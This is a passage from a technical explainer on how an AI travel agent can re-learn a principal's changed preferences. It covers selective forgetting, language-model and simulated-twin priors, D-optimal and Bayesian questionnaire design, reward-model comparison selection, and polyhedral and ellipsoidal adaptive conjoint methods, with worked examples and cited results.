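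The agent may suspect the wrong partworth. An hour becomes worth more money when the principal cares more about time, but also when they care less about money. In the second case, an agent that adds variance only to the time partworth will keep undervaluing every other perk. The agent should therefore add variance to both the price and time partworths, and at least a little to all the others so that the answers can reveal a change it didn't suspect.

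Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, use the prediction errors themselves to decide what to loosen. Their program chooses one of several language-model responses for a user and sees the user's rating of that response only. It tracks its uncertainty in a matrix, and each rating reduces the uncertainty for responses with similar features. But if the program's error is larger than its recent average for that user, it adds some uncertainty back:

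new uncertainty = old uncertainty + *η* × error² × *gg*ᵀ

Here *g* is a list of numbers describing the response and the user, and *η* sets the strength of the effect. A cap keeps the uncertainty from exceeding its starting level.

A travel agent could do the same with the differences between two flights. If the principal swaps a slow flight for one that costs $160 more and saves two hours, the agent would become less sure about that combination of price and time, without having to decide which of the two partworths had changed. If both flights offered a window seat, its belief about seats wouldn't change.

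Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy also calculate that if two of ten partworths have changed and the agent's estimates of all ten were equally certain, widening the uncertainty on all ten adds five times as much total uncertainty as widening it on only the two that changed.

### How well selective forgetting works

They tested the program on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. They kept 5,011 interactions in which a user gave four responses clearly different ratings. After training the program on part of the data, they reversed all the ratings of some users, so that their favorite responses became their least liked. The table shows the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ten passes through the data with half the users' ratings reversed.

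| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Selective forgetting | 0.641 |
| Full reset when errors become large | 0.621 |
| Same exploration, no forgetting | 0.616 |
| Uniform forgetting, mild | 0.614 |
| Always choosing the predicted favorite, with updates | 0.601 |
| Uniform forgetting, strong | 0.581 |
| Keeping only recent data (best of three settings) | 0.560 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |
| Never updating the old model | 0.541 |

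When 75% of users' preferences were reversed, the model that never updated scored 0.480, worse than the 0.537 from choosing at random. When nobody's preferences changed, selective forgetting scored 0.681, almost the same as the 0.684 from always choosing the predicted favorite.

However, the benefit depended on a large change and plenty of data. Selective forgetting added only 0.002 to the score of the version without forgetting, both with a quarter of users reversed and in a test with gradual drift. After a single pass, the program did no better than always choosing the predicted favorite when half the users had changed, and slightly worse when a quarter had. An agent that asks five questions has an amount of data closer to that of the first pass than the tenth.

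The experiment also didn't test users who change only some of their preferences, which is the case that matters most here. The changed users reversed every rating, whereas a principal with a new job may change two preferences and keep the other eight. A smaller simulation with known preferences also reversed all of them. The argument for loosening only some of one person's partworths is therefore still mainly mathematical.

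### Starting from a language model's guess

An agent could also ask a language model what the principal probably wants now. Agentic-Priors, a method that Arcanjo and colleagues published in October 2026, turns such a guess into a prior in three steps. First, the model reads a description of the choice and, if available, of the person, and estimates trade-offs such as the price of an hour saved. The program then fixes the price partworth and converts the other answers to match. Finally, it puts a wide normal distribution around each partworth, with the same width for all of them after adjusting for the attributes' units. It updates these distributions as the person makes choices.

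The researchers tested this on 100 people from each of seven datasets. Before any choices, it predicted better than an uninformed prior in all seven:

| Dataset | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Everyday trips in London | 40 |
| Swiss intercity travel | 37 |
| Cars, United States | 19 |
| Beer | 13 |
| Credit cards | 12 |
| Cars, China | 7 |
| Electric cars | 5 |

The two largest gains look bigger than they are, because the uninformed prior did worse than chance on both travel datasets. On the London, beer and electric-car data, a single observed choice closed the accuracy gap.

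Arcanjo and colleagues compared the model's guess with priors fitted to surveys of other people. By log-loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions, the guess did about as well as a prior fitted to roughly 6 to 40 people. By accuracy, it matched a prior fitted to about six at most, except on the beer data. Leaving out the description of the person made little difference on most datasets, so the guess relied mainly on general knowledge about flights or cars.

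The language model's stated ranges for its guesses were also far too narrow. In tests on the Swiss data, the researchers had to widen them about 16-fold before the program learned from new choices as fast as it did with their fixed spread. Asking the model eight times and using the spread of its answers didn't solve the problem, because that spread was also too narrow. An agent that used such ranges without widening them could replace one overconfident belief with another.

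These tests involved new users, not people whose preferences had changed. The agent could use a language model to predict how a new baby affects the value of travel time, then center the "changed" part of a mixture on that prediction. Nobody has shown that this works better than centering it on the old estimate, and the small benefit from personal descriptions is a reason for caution.

Population surveys may also help an existing principal's agent by showing which partworths tend to go together. The agent can then use an answer about one attribute to update its estimates for others. When Arcanjo and colleagues built this pattern from survey data into their prior, learning from observed choices was faster on six of the seven datasets. An agent could combine the pattern with its old estimates for its principal.

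### Letting a simulated principal answer

A bolder proposal is to put the questions to a simulated principal, a language model that answers in the person's place. Fatigue wouldn't affect its answers, and the real principal wouldn't have to answer anything.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Your Reviews Replicate You* (Xuan, Hwang and Lee, 2026). The researchers built "digital twins" of 200 active members of a Reddit forum about computer monitors, using up to 1,000 posts and comments from each. They tested the twins on 163 reviews in which a member had compared two features, such as two types of screen panel, and stated a preference. They gave each twin only what the member had written before that review. The paper reports that the twins matched the stated preference 87.73% of the time, although its count of 149 correct answers out of 163 is 91%.

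Each of these comparisons involved a single feature, so the test doesn't show whether a twin can weigh price against time. A twin could also score well by finding an earlier post with the same opinion, or by picking the feature that most people like. The twins later answered 3,200 conjoint questions, but the real members never answered them for comparison.

Studies that did compare simulated answers with real people's choices found much weaker results. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, used five language models to repeat six political conjoint studies with a total of 13 setups. Each simulated respondent received a real participant's demographic details and the same options. The models matched the overall popularity of individual attribute levels. They often got the direction of an effect right but its size wrong, and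 they did not reach the researchers' threshold for predicting individual choices in any setup. The results also varied more between models than sampling error would explain.

Demographic details reveal much less about a person than years of posts or bookings, and the researchers deliberately avoided the most advanced models. But other studies support the same conclusion. In one choice experiment in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins predicted less than 60% of individual choices correctly. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared 14,000 simulated respondents with the real Europeans they represented. The simulated answers varied along about five independent dimensions and the real ones along nearly ten, as if the models were applying a simple rule to a few personal details. The study concludes that its results don't support using such respondents as twins of individual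 people.

Even a good average can be too imprecise for the travel agent. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a laptop study in which GPT-3.5's estimates for memory and storage were 64–90% of what people would pay. With an error of that size, the agent would value an hour worth $100 at $64 to $90.

A more basic problem in re-elicitation is that a twin built from the principal's history will tend to repeat the old preferences. Suppose the agent has widened its belief to a standard deviation of $30 and then asks the twin 20 questions. If the answers point to $60 and the agent treats them as the principal's own, its standard deviation shrinks to about $4, making it overconfident again even though it has learned nothing new. The principal's own four answers would then move the estimate only to $67 instead of $96.

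Simulated answers can be useful when enough real ones are available to correct them. In *Agentic Economic Modeling*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) used 10% of the human answers from a large conjoint study of delivery options to train a program that predicts people's choices from a language model's choices and the options on offer. Adding the corrected simulated answers reduced the average percentage error in the partworths by more than 16 points compared with using the 10% alone. Estimating the partworths directly from the language model's raw choices increased the error slightly.

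But their 10% contained a very large number of choices from many customers, and one principal's five answers can't support such a correction. A company with many users could learn a correction from all of them, though it might not fit someone whose preferences have just changed. Hung and colleagues suggest that researchers try out a study on simulated respondents before running it with people. For a single principal, it is safer to use the twin in the same way, with the agent testing its draft questions on the twin and keeping the twin's answers out of its estimates.

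## Measuring how much a set of questions can teach

An agent can compare questionnaires before it asks anything. Starting from a guess at the partworths, it can calculate how precisely the answers to each questionnaire would let it estimate them. Survey designers have refined this calculation for decades, but they usually have more reason to trust their guess than an agent does after drift, because the agent's guess comes from a model it already suspects is wrong.

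### The information matrix

A choice between two flights depends only on how they differ. If the faster flight costs $60 more and saves one hour, the differences are x = (−0.6, 1), with price in hundreds of dollars and a minus sign because paying more lowers utility. Multiplying each difference by its partworth and adding the results gives the difference in utility, βᵀx. At the original partworths, β = (1.0, 0.6), this is −0.6 + 0.6 = 0, so the principal is equally likely to take either flight.

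In the logit model, the probability of taking the faster flight is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βᵀx)). The log-likelihood of the principal's answer is log p for the faster flight and log(1 − p) for the slower one. Its slope with respect to β is (y − p)x, where y is 1 for the faster flight and 0 for the slower one, and its curvature is −p(1 − p)xxᵀ. Where the curve is sharp, even a small error in the partworths makes the answers noticeably less likely, so curvature measures information. Dropping the minus sign and adding up the questions gives the information matrix:

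M = Σ p(1 − p) xxᵀ

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the answer. It is 0.25 when the principal is equally likely to choose either flight, 0.09 when the odds are 90 to 10, and about 0.01 when they are 99 to 1. The agent learns very little from a question whose answer it can already predict. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares such a question to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

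The outer product xxᵀ is a table of the differences multiplied together in pairs. Its diagonal contains the squared differences, which show how much the question involves each attribute. Tripling every difference multiplies these squares by nine, so larger trade-offs are more informative as long as the answer stays hard to predict. The other entries show which partworths the question measures in combination, here those for time and price.

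The curvature does not depend on the answer, y, so the agent can calculate M before asking. It still needs p, which requires a guess at the partworths. For questions with more than two options, *Generating Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Experiments in R* (Traets, Gil Sanchez and Vandebroek, 2020) gives the general form Xᵀ(P − ppᵀ)X for each question, where X lists the options' attributes, p lists their probabilities, and P is the diagonal matrix of those probabilities.

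The inverse of M approximates the variances and covariances of the estimated partworths when there are many answers. When there are only a few, the inverse is better for ranking questionnaires than for predicting actual errors.

### D-error and the problem with perfect balance

D-error turns the matrix into a single number:

D-error = det(M⁻¹)^(1/K)

Here K is the number of partworths. The determinant reflects the volume of the region in which the true partworths probably lie, so a lower D-error means a smaller region. D-errors are comparable only between designs for the same experiment, according to *What is D-error?*, a guide to the survey-design software cbcTools.

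Since p(1 − p) is highest when the answer is a toss-up, it is tempting to balance every question. Suppose the agent offers one hour for $60 and then three hours for $180. At the original partworths, both questions are perfectly balanced, and the matrix is

M = 0.25 × [0.36, −0.6; −0.6, 1] + 0.25 × [3.24, −5.4; −5.4, 9] = [0.9, −1.5; −1.5, 2.5]

where the semicolons separate rows. Its determinant is 0.9 × 2.5 − 1.5² = 0. The matrix is singular, meaning that it has no inverse, and the D-error is infinite. Both questions charge $60 an hour, so the second only repeats the first with higher stakes.

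If the second question is instead three hours for $60, the principal would take the offer 77% of the time, so p(1 − p) falls to 0.178. But the determinant rises to 0.064 and the D-error is about 3.95, so this less balanced questionnaire can be used to estimate both partworths, unlike the balanced one.

The problem isn't limited to two attributes. If every question is exactly balanced at β, then xᵀβ = 0 for each of them, and multiplying the matrix by β gives

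Mβ = Σ p(1 − p) x(xᵀβ) = 0

The matrix is singular because it turns β, a nonzero list of numbers, into zeros. The answers therefore contain no information about a change of scale, which multiplies all the partworths by the same factor. For example, someone who is indifferent between two flights will take each one half the time, however carefully they choose.

The scale cancels out of ratios, so balanced questions can still determine every ratio if they cover enough different trade-offs. The agent can then choose correctly, because the best option depends only on ratios. But it would need the scale to judge whether a correction was noise.

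But this works only if the questions are balanced at the principal's current preferences. When the partworths have drifted to 1.0 for both price and time, the answers to questions at $60 an hour depend only on the time partworth minus 0.6 times the price partworth, which is 0.4. Partworths of 2.0 for price and 1.6 for time would give the same answers, although an hour would be worth $80 instead of $100. The agent can learn that an hour is now worth more than $60, but not how much more. If its next decision is about a flight that costs $80 per hour saved, it should ask about a trade-off at $80. To estimate the new value, it has to ask at several prices per hour.

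The table compares four pairs of questions, first at the original partworths and then at the new ones. Each standard error assumes one answer to each question and no earlier information.

| Two questions | D-error at $60 an hour | Standard error of an hour's value | D-error at $100 an hour | Standard error of an hour's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour for $60, 3 hours for $180 | infinite | $63 | infinite | infinite |
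| 3 hours for $180, asked twice | infinite | $47 | infinite | infinite |
| 1 hour for $60, 3 hours for $60 | 3.95 | $200 | 6.16 | $426 |
| 3 hours for $30, 3 hours for $330 | 0.74 | $61 | 0.93 | $62 |

Repeating one balanced question gives the best estimate of an hour's value if that value hasn't changed, but no estimate if it has. Among pairs in which both questions save three hours, the last pair has nearly the lowest D-error. At the exact optimum, the principal would take the faster flight about 82% of the time in one question and 18% in the other. The last pair's prices also span values from $10 to $110 an hour, so the change to $100 barely reduces precision.

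These standard errors are large because one choice reveals little. When the two options are exactly balanced, the standard error from one answer is $200 divided by the number of hours at stake. For a three-hour saving that is $67, well above the $20 used earlier. Asking the last pair of questions 16 times would reduce the standard error to about $15, but few principals would answer 32 questions, so the agent has to combine the new answers with what it already knows.

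### Choosing what to be precise about

D-error treats imprecision in any partworth as worth reducing. Other criteria summarize the same matrix differently:

| Criterion | Quantity to minimize | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| D | det(M⁻¹)^(1/K) | Learning all the partworths together |
| A | Average of the diagonal of M⁻¹ | A low average variance across partworths |
| C | gᵀM⁻¹g | One ratio, such as the value of an hour |
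| I | Average of xᵀM⁻¹x over future choices | Predicting those choices |

In the C criterion, g is the rate at which the ratio changes with each partworth. For an hour worth $60, g is (−60, 100), and the square root of gᵀM⁻¹g is the standard error in the table above. At the original partworths, the repeated balanced question scores better on C, while the widely spaced pair scores better on D. An agent that only trades money against time could reasonably use C, provided it doesn't rely too heavily on the old value.

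A-error depends on the units. For the pair with a D-error of 3.95, the variance is 28.9 for the price partworth and 2.4 for the time partworth, so price makes up most of the average. If the agent measured price in single dollars, the price variance would shrink to 0.003 and time would make up most of the average. One reason to prefer D-error is that changing units multiplies it by the same factor for every questionnaire, so their ranking stays the same.

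I-optimality requires a list of the choices the agent expects to face. A principal who flies mostly short routes will rarely have to decide about saving eight hours, so the agent can tolerate a poor prediction there. When the agent doesn't know which choices are coming, D-optimality is a sensible default. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz, which shows that in a linear model a D-optimal design also minimizes the largest prediction variance. But the theorem assumes the designer can divide questions in any proportion, so with only five questions it holds approximately at best.

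All these criteria depend on which partworths the model contains. According to cbcTools, D-optimal designs prioritize precision about main effects over interactions, where the effect of one attribute depends on another. For example, a principal may value an hour differently on holiday than on work trips. Unless the agent adds a partworth for this interaction, it may be unable to detect the difference, even with a questionnaire that has a very low D-error.

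### Concentrating on the partworths in doubt

Earlier answers also contain information, and the agent can add it to the matrix. If V is the covariance matrix of its starting belief, with the extra variance for possible drift, the combined information is V⁻¹ + M. Shen and colleagues call a design that includes past data in this way "past-aware". When the agent considers adding one question, the determinant of the combined matrix grows by a simple factor:

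1 + p(1 − p) xᵀVx

The last part, xᵀVx, is the variance of the agent's belief about the difference in utility between the two options. A question is therefore useful when the principal's answer is hard to predict and the agent is unsure how strongly the principal prefers one option over the other.

Suppose the agent has widened its standard deviations to 0.5 for both the price and time partworths, but knows the partworth of a window seat to within 0.05. A question that trades three hours against $180 multiplies the determinant by 1.77, while an equally balanced question that trades a window seat against $30 multiplies it by only 1.006. Choosing questions by the determinant therefore concentrates them on price and time without further instruction.

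The starting belief also removes the singularity, because it gives the agent some information about the scale. Even perfectly balanced questions then leave the agent with a finite D-error. The agent should still widen its belief about the scale if the principal may be answering more carelessly than before.

Ordinary D-error also rewards the agent for asking about partworths that don't matter for the decisions ahead, such as the one for airport lounges. To avoid this, the agent can invert the combined matrix, keep only the rows and columns for the partworths that it thinks have drifted, and minimize the determinant of that smaller block:

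targeted D-error = det([(V⁻¹ + M)⁻¹]ₛ)^(1/k)

Here S marks the suspected partworths and k is their number.

The agent should invert the matrix before removing price from it. For the pair with a D-error of 3.95, this gives a standard error of 1.55 for the time partworth. Removing price first would give 0.73, because that treats the price partworth as known, and the agent would then be too confident that time, and not price, had changed. The targeted version also can't correct a wrong list of suspects, so the agent should ask a question outside the list when it has one to spare.

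### From orthogonal to Bayesian designs

Survey researchers traditionally used orthogonal designs, in which the attributes vary independently, so high prices appear with short flights as often as with long ones. *Approximation of Bayesian Efficiency in Experimental Choice Designs* (Bliemer, Rose and Hess, 2006) explains why these designs became less common. Independence between attributes is valuable in a linear model, but choice models aren't linear. Their precision depends on the differences between the options and on the choice probabilities, and orthogonality doesn't account for the probabilities. An orthogonal design can also include many questions in which one flight is both cheaper and faster, so almost everyone gives the same answer.

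Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, showed how to design questions using a reasonable guess at the partworths instead of setting them all to zero. Across five designs, this reduced the number of respondents needed for a given precision by 10–50%. Their measure weighs utility balance against orthogonality, equal use of each attribute level, and little overlap between options, so they did not recommend maximizing balance alone.

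A single guess can be wrong, so Sándor and Wedel (2001), in *Designing Conjoint Choice Experiments Using Managers' Prior Beliefs*, asked managers for their guesses and how uncertain they were. They then optimized the design over the whole range of plausible partworths. In their application, standard errors were 30–50% lower.

A design of this kind minimizes the Bayesian D-error, which is the D-error averaged over the prior. In a simplified version of the earlier mixture, there is a 27% chance that an hour is still worth $60 and a 73% chance that it is worth $100. The pair offering three hours for $30 and for $330 then has a Bayesian D-error of 0.27 × 0.74 + 0.73 × 0.93 = 0.88, compared with 5.56 for the pair offering one and three hours for $60.

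With a continuous prior, the computer draws many sets of partworths from it, calculates the design's D-error for each set and averages the D-errors. Bliemer and colleagues point out that a search may have to do this for millions of designs, and they compare ways of spacing the draws systematically so that fewer are needed. The agent can use its widened old belief as the prior.

### Searching for a good set of questions

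Even a small problem has too many combinations to check them all. There are about 2.5 billion ways to choose five questions from 200. Most software therefore starts with a random set and improves it.

Traets and colleagues provide two such methods. The modified Fedorov algorithm replaces whole options with others from a list and keeps a swap if it lowers the error. Coordinate exchange changes one attribute of one option at a time, such as the price of the second flight in the third question. It tries every level, keeps the best, and repeats until a full pass through the design brings no improvement. Coordinate exchange is much faster for large designs. The Fedorov method lets the user rule out combinations in advance, which would suit an agent meant to show only flights that exist.

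Both methods can get stuck in a design that no single change improves, so researchers usually run them from several random starts. *Constructing Bayesian Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Experiments by Simulated Annealing* (Mao, Kessels and van der Zanden, 2024) tests simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse design early in the search to escape. Given the same computing time, it produced more efficient designs than coordinate exchange in every test case. The coordinate-exchange designs were on average 96.4% as efficient as the simulated-annealing designs when the prior assumed strong preferences and was very uncertain, and 99.5% as efficient when it assumed weak preferences and was fairly certain. For an agent, the choice of algorithm probably matters much less than whether the prior is right.

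### When the prior is wrong

The most useful test of this comes from transport research. In *D-efficient or deficient?*, Walker, Wang and colleagues (2018) generated ten designs, each with 200 questions, for a choice between two modes of travel that differed in time and cost. Most of the designs that used a prior assumed that an hour was worth $20. They then simulated travelers whose true value of an hour ranged from $0 to $100.

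The D-efficient design with a fixed prior of $20 did well when the true value was between $10 and $30. Below $5 and above $40, it was the worst of the main designs, and above $50 its estimates deteriorated badly. Its questions clustered around trade-offs of $20 an hour, so travelers with a much higher value nearly always took the faster option. A Bayesian design with a standard deviation of $6 failed at about the same value. With a standard deviation of $12, it didn't fail until around $80, where the random and orthogonal designs also began to fail.

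Above $50, the most robust design was an orthogonal one from which the researchers had removed every question where one option was both cheaper and faster. They concluded that a random design, the easiest to make, arguably performed as well as any, and that efficient designs are worth using only with excellent priors.

Collecting a prior first didn't help much. Walker and colleagues also simulated surveys with 1,000 responses, in which the first 50 or 200 set the prior for the rest. These two-stage surveys did better at extreme values of time but worse at moderate ones than a single-stage design that used no prior and left out one-sided questions.

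Other results are more favorable to efficient designs. Huber and Zwerina found that the gains from these designs shrank but remained substantial when the assumed partworths were badly wrong. Walker and colleagues describe an earlier study of airline choice in which two Bayesian designs, based on pilot surveys, gave lower standard errors than an orthogonal one. In their own more complex test, on when Danish commuters leave for work, the results were mixed. For two of the four attributes, an efficient design and a random one were about equally sensitive to wrong priors.

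Much of the disagreement probably depends on whether the questions still offer trade-offs on both sides of the true one. Traets and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the test with 20 questions. A confident prior around $20 an hour gave the best design when the true value of time was between $10 and $30, but above $35 it did worse than a prior that specified only that time has a positive value. A prior that treated every value from about $10 to $78 as equally likely gave the most efficient design from $13 to $80. They recommend always using a distribution instead of a single guess.

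After preferences drift, the agent's prior is usually wrong. In the running example, the value of an hour rises by two thirds. The same proportional rise would take Walker's travelers from $20 to about $33, just outside the range where the confident design did well. The agent should therefore widen its belief both before choosing questions and before interpreting the answers, and include prices well above and below the old trade-off. It should also leave out flights that are worse in every respect.

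Wide spacing also has limits. If an hour were now worth $200, the pair offering three hours for $30 and for $330 would have a standard error of $582, because the principal would almost always pay. The good performance of random designs also does not carry over easily to an agent, because five randomly selected questions may miss the trade-offs that matter, whereas 200 cover the whole range.

### Choosing comparisons for reward models

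AI developers face a similar problem when they collect human preferences to train language models. They often ask people which of two responses is better, then use the answers to fit a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a response. The usual statistical model for these judgments, the Bradley–Terry model, is the two-option logit, so its information matrix has the same form, with numerical features of the responses in place of price and time.

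Shen and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing which pairs to label, using three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and two datasets about helpful and harmless responses. In each round, they used each method to pick between 125 and 1,000 pairs from thousands of candidates. Because neural networks aren't linear, they applied the D criterion to the features in the network's last layer, whose weighted sum is the predicted reward.

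The tested methods differ in which of the information matrix's two factors they use. One picked the pairs whose outcome was closest to 50–50, which maximizes p(1 − p) alone. Another picked the most varied differences and ignored p. D-optimal selection uses both factors, and it led to more accurate rankings of responses and more stable results than the alternatives, with or without past data. It also did better with smaller batches and more frequent retraining, which supports updating between questions. But the labels came from other reward models rather than people, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the methods handle tired or inconsistent answers. Even the smallest batch was far larger than a questionnaire for one principal.

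Some researchers simplify the matrix by leaving out p(1 − p). *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) argues that designs based on this linear approximation may not be optimal. It uses the full matrix to choose both comparisons and annotators. A review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), notes that nobody has fully studied how accurate such local approximations are when the reward model is a deep network. An agent with a dozen explicit partworths mostly avoids this problem.

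More precise partworths matter only if they lead to better actions. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, therefore start from the performance of the trained model. They study direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They prove that, with enough labels, the model's shortfall from the best possible one is proportional, up to constant factors, to

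trace(WΣ⁻¹) / n

Here n is the number of labels, Σ is the average outer product of the differences, and W gives more weight to errors that would change the model's behavior. This expression has the same form as the I-optimality criterion, which weights errors by how much they affect predictions of future choices, except that Σ leaves out the factor p(1 − p).

In simulations with 12 features, their design reduced the shortfall by 4–44% compared with an earlier method based on optimal design, and by 58–61% compared with a method that selects pairs using the current model's estimated rewards. Choosing pairs from the responses the starting model already favored worked poorly. A travel agent could make the same mistake by asking only about flights it would have booked anyway.

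Han and colleagues then trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on 50% or 60% of 160,800 human comparisons. GPT-4.1, as judge, chose the trained model's responses more often when their design had selected the comparisons than when the selection was arbitrary. Arbitrary selection is a weak baseline, and the model is very small by current standards.

In their simulations, a design that used the starting model's parameters as its prior did almost as well as one that used the true parameters. But the proof guarantees this only when the two sets of parameters are close, and an agent that is re-eliciting preferences can't assume that they are.

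## Choosing each question in the light of the last answer

An agent that doubts its prior can choose questions one at a time, so that each answer corrects the prior before the next question. After each answer, the agent updates the posterior, scores the candidate questions, and asks the best one.

Suppose the agent has widened its belief about the value of an hour to $60, give or take $30, and treats the price partworth as known. In each question, it offers to save the principal five hours at a price it thinks the principal is equally likely to accept or reject.

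| Offer | Answer | New estimate of an hour | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | $60 | $30 |
| Five hours for $300 | Yes | $76 | $25 |
| Five hours for $380 | Yes | $88 | $22 |
| Five hours for $440 | No | $78 | $20 |

The principal now values an hour at $100. The first two answers moved the questions toward that value, whereas the questions in a fixed questionnaire built around $60 would have stayed near $60. In the third answer, the principal refused an offer that their preferences favored, which someone who values an hour at $100 would do 35% of the time.

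### Cutting down the set of possible partworths

Polyhedral methods keep a set of possible partworths instead of a probability distribution. If the principal pays $90 to save an hour, an hour must be worth at least $90 to them, so the program rules out every lower value. With several partworths, the possible values form a polyhedron (a many-sided shape), and each answer removes part of it.

For example, suppose an hour is worth between $40 and $140 to the principal and a window seat between $0 and $40. The possible combinations form a rectangle whose longer side is the value of an hour. The agent halves that side by asking whether the principal would pay $90 to save an hour. If they say yes, an hour is worth between $90 and $140. That is still the wider range, so the agent next asks about $115. If they say no to $115, an hour is worth between $90 and $115. The window seat now has the wider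 range, so the agent asks whether it is worth $20.

Most real questions involve several attributes at once, so the cuts run at an angle and the shape becomes irregular. Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004), in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, design each question in three steps:

1. Find the center of the shape and approximate the shape with an ellipsoid, whose longest axis is easy to calculate.
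2. Find the two points where that axis meets the boundary. Each point is a complete set of partworths, and the two sets disagree about as much as the earlier answers allow.
3. Design one option for each of these two imaginary people. The program gives both the same budget, prices each feature at its partworth at the center, and picks the features that each person would like best.

The two options have about the same total value under the center's partworths, so someone with those partworths would be nearly indifferent between them. The cut therefore passes close to the center and removes about half of the shape, whichever option the principal chooses. Cutting across the longest axis also keeps the shape from becoming long and thin, which would leave one combination of partworths poorly known. For questions with four options, the program uses the four end points of the two longest axes.

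Toubia and colleagues compared this method with random questions, an orthogonal design, and a design tailored to the average partworths from a simulated pretest. In each condition, 1,000 simulated respondents answered 16 questions with four options each. The table shows the error in the partworths as a fraction of their average size. The estimates come from hierarchical Bayes, which combines each person's answers with those of the other respondents.

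| Consistency of answers | Differences between people | Random | Orthogonal | Tailored to the average | Polyhedral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Large | 0.595 | 0.815 | 0.611 | 0.570 |
| High | Small | 0.446 | 0.692 | 0.769 | 0.418 |
| Low | Large | 0.892 | 0.904 | 0.883 | 0.928 |
| Low | Small | 1.027 | 0.964 | 1.018 | 1.033 |

Adapting the questions helped when people answered consistently, though random questions did almost as well. When answers were inconsistent, the polyhedral questions had the largest error in both rows. The researchers concluded that it may be best not to customize the questions in that case.

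The benefit was larger when the estimates used only the person's own answers, which is closer to the situation of an agent with one principal. In the table's first condition, the error fell from 0.812 with random questions to 0.542 with polyhedral ones, and the share of correctly predicted choices rose from 58% to 64%. When answers were inconsistent, polyhedral questions also did best if people differed a lot, but the orthogonal design still did better if people were similar.

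A travel agent may well face the less favorable conditions. If one option had the best level of an attribute, the other had the worst, and they were otherwise identical, an average respondent would choose the better one 73% of the time in the low-consistency condition and over 99% of the time in the high-consistency condition. The principal in the running example also follows their own preferences only 73% of the time when offered five hours for $400.

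Toubia and colleagues then used the method to help a business school redesign its executive programs. In a web survey, 354 people answered 12 questions about programs with eight features. Estimates from the earlier answers predicted later choices little better than chance, which suggests that the questions split the remaining possibilities about evenly, but random answers would have produced the same pattern. The survey shows that the method is practical, but because all the respondents received polyhedral questions, it doesn't show that the method beats a fixed questionnaire.

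### A guarantee of convergence

There is also no proof that the original method will shrink the set of possible partworths to a single point. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, attribute this to the way the method builds questions. It chooses the options first, and those options determine the cut, so two questions in a row can cut the set in almost the same direction without narrowing it in another.

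Their method decides on the cuts first. It finds the smallest ball that contains all the remaining possibilities, plans a round of perpendicular cuts through the ball's center, and designs a question for each cut. If *m* partworths are free to vary, a round takes *m* questions and multiplies the limit on the ball's radius by at least as small a factor as

√(1 − 1/*m*)

With two free partworths, eight questions are enough to reduce the largest possible error to a quarter of its initial limit. The same guarantee requires 40 questions with four free partworths and 270 with ten. These are worst-case figures, and in an illustrative experiment the new method converged about as fast as the original. But a guarantee that requires 40 questions is of little use to an agent that can ask only five. The proof also assumes that people never answer wrongly.

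### Allowing for wrong answers

One wrong answer can make a polyhedral method permanently rule out the true value. Given the three answers in the first table, the program would have put the value of an hour between $76 and $88. No later answer could have brought the estimate back to $100, because the program would already have ruled that value out. The agent in the table keeps a probability distribution instead. In that distribution, $100 is still plausible, at about one standard deviation above the estimate, so further answers can correct the mistake.

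Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, fix the problem by giving the rejected part of the shape a lower probability instead of deleting it. Suppose people choose the option they prefer 85% of the time and a question splits the shape in half. The half that fits the answer then gets 85% of the probability and the other half 15%. This is the same as mixing two beliefs, weighted 70% on the half that fits the answer and 30% on the whole original shape.

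Every answer doubles the number of shapes in the mixture, so 16 questions produce 65,536 shapes. To avoid delays, the program processes those with the largest weights until it reaches a time limit. It assumes the same error rate for every question, whereas in the logit model people make more errors when the options are close in value. Toubia and colleagues report that varying the assumed rate within a wide range had little effect on predictions.

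In simulations with eight questions, a version that also used prior information did at least as well as the original in 15 of 16 comparisons. When answers were inconsistent and people were similar, it lowered the error from 0.630 to 0.595, close to the orthogonal design's 0.604. However, the researchers assumed perfect information from a pretest, which an agent whose principal has changed does not have. They also ran an experiment with 2,255 wine consumers, who each answered two sets of questions and then ranked cases of wine for a prize draw. They judged the new method promising compared with existing ones.

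The first table uses a simpler approach, the ellipsoidal method, for a single partworth. *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Sauré and Vielma, 2019) represents the agent's belief with a normal distribution, whose surfaces of equal probability density are ellipsoids. After an answer, the exact posterior is no longer normal, so the program replaces it with the normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance. This is fast because an answer depends on the partworths only through the difference in utility between the two options, so the program integrates over just that one number, even if there are a dozen partworths.

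The polyhedral method chooses questions for both an even split and a cut across the longest axis, but has no rule for weighing one against the other. Sauré and Vielma derive the exact trade-off. When the agent's belief is normally distributed and the question has two options, the expected D-error after the question depends only on the mean and variance of the difference in utility between the options. The best question has a small expected difference and a large variance, and an optimization program can search for it without listing every possible question.

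In simulations, the ellipsoidal method estimated partworths more accurately and predicted choices better than the polyhedral methods. It kept this advantage when its prior was not centered on the true population average, which matters for re-elicitation.

There is less evidence from real respondents. *Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires* describes another method designed to work even when some answers are wrong. The method did better than existing questionnaires in most comparisons, both in simulations and in an online experiment with 500 people.

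### Expected information gain

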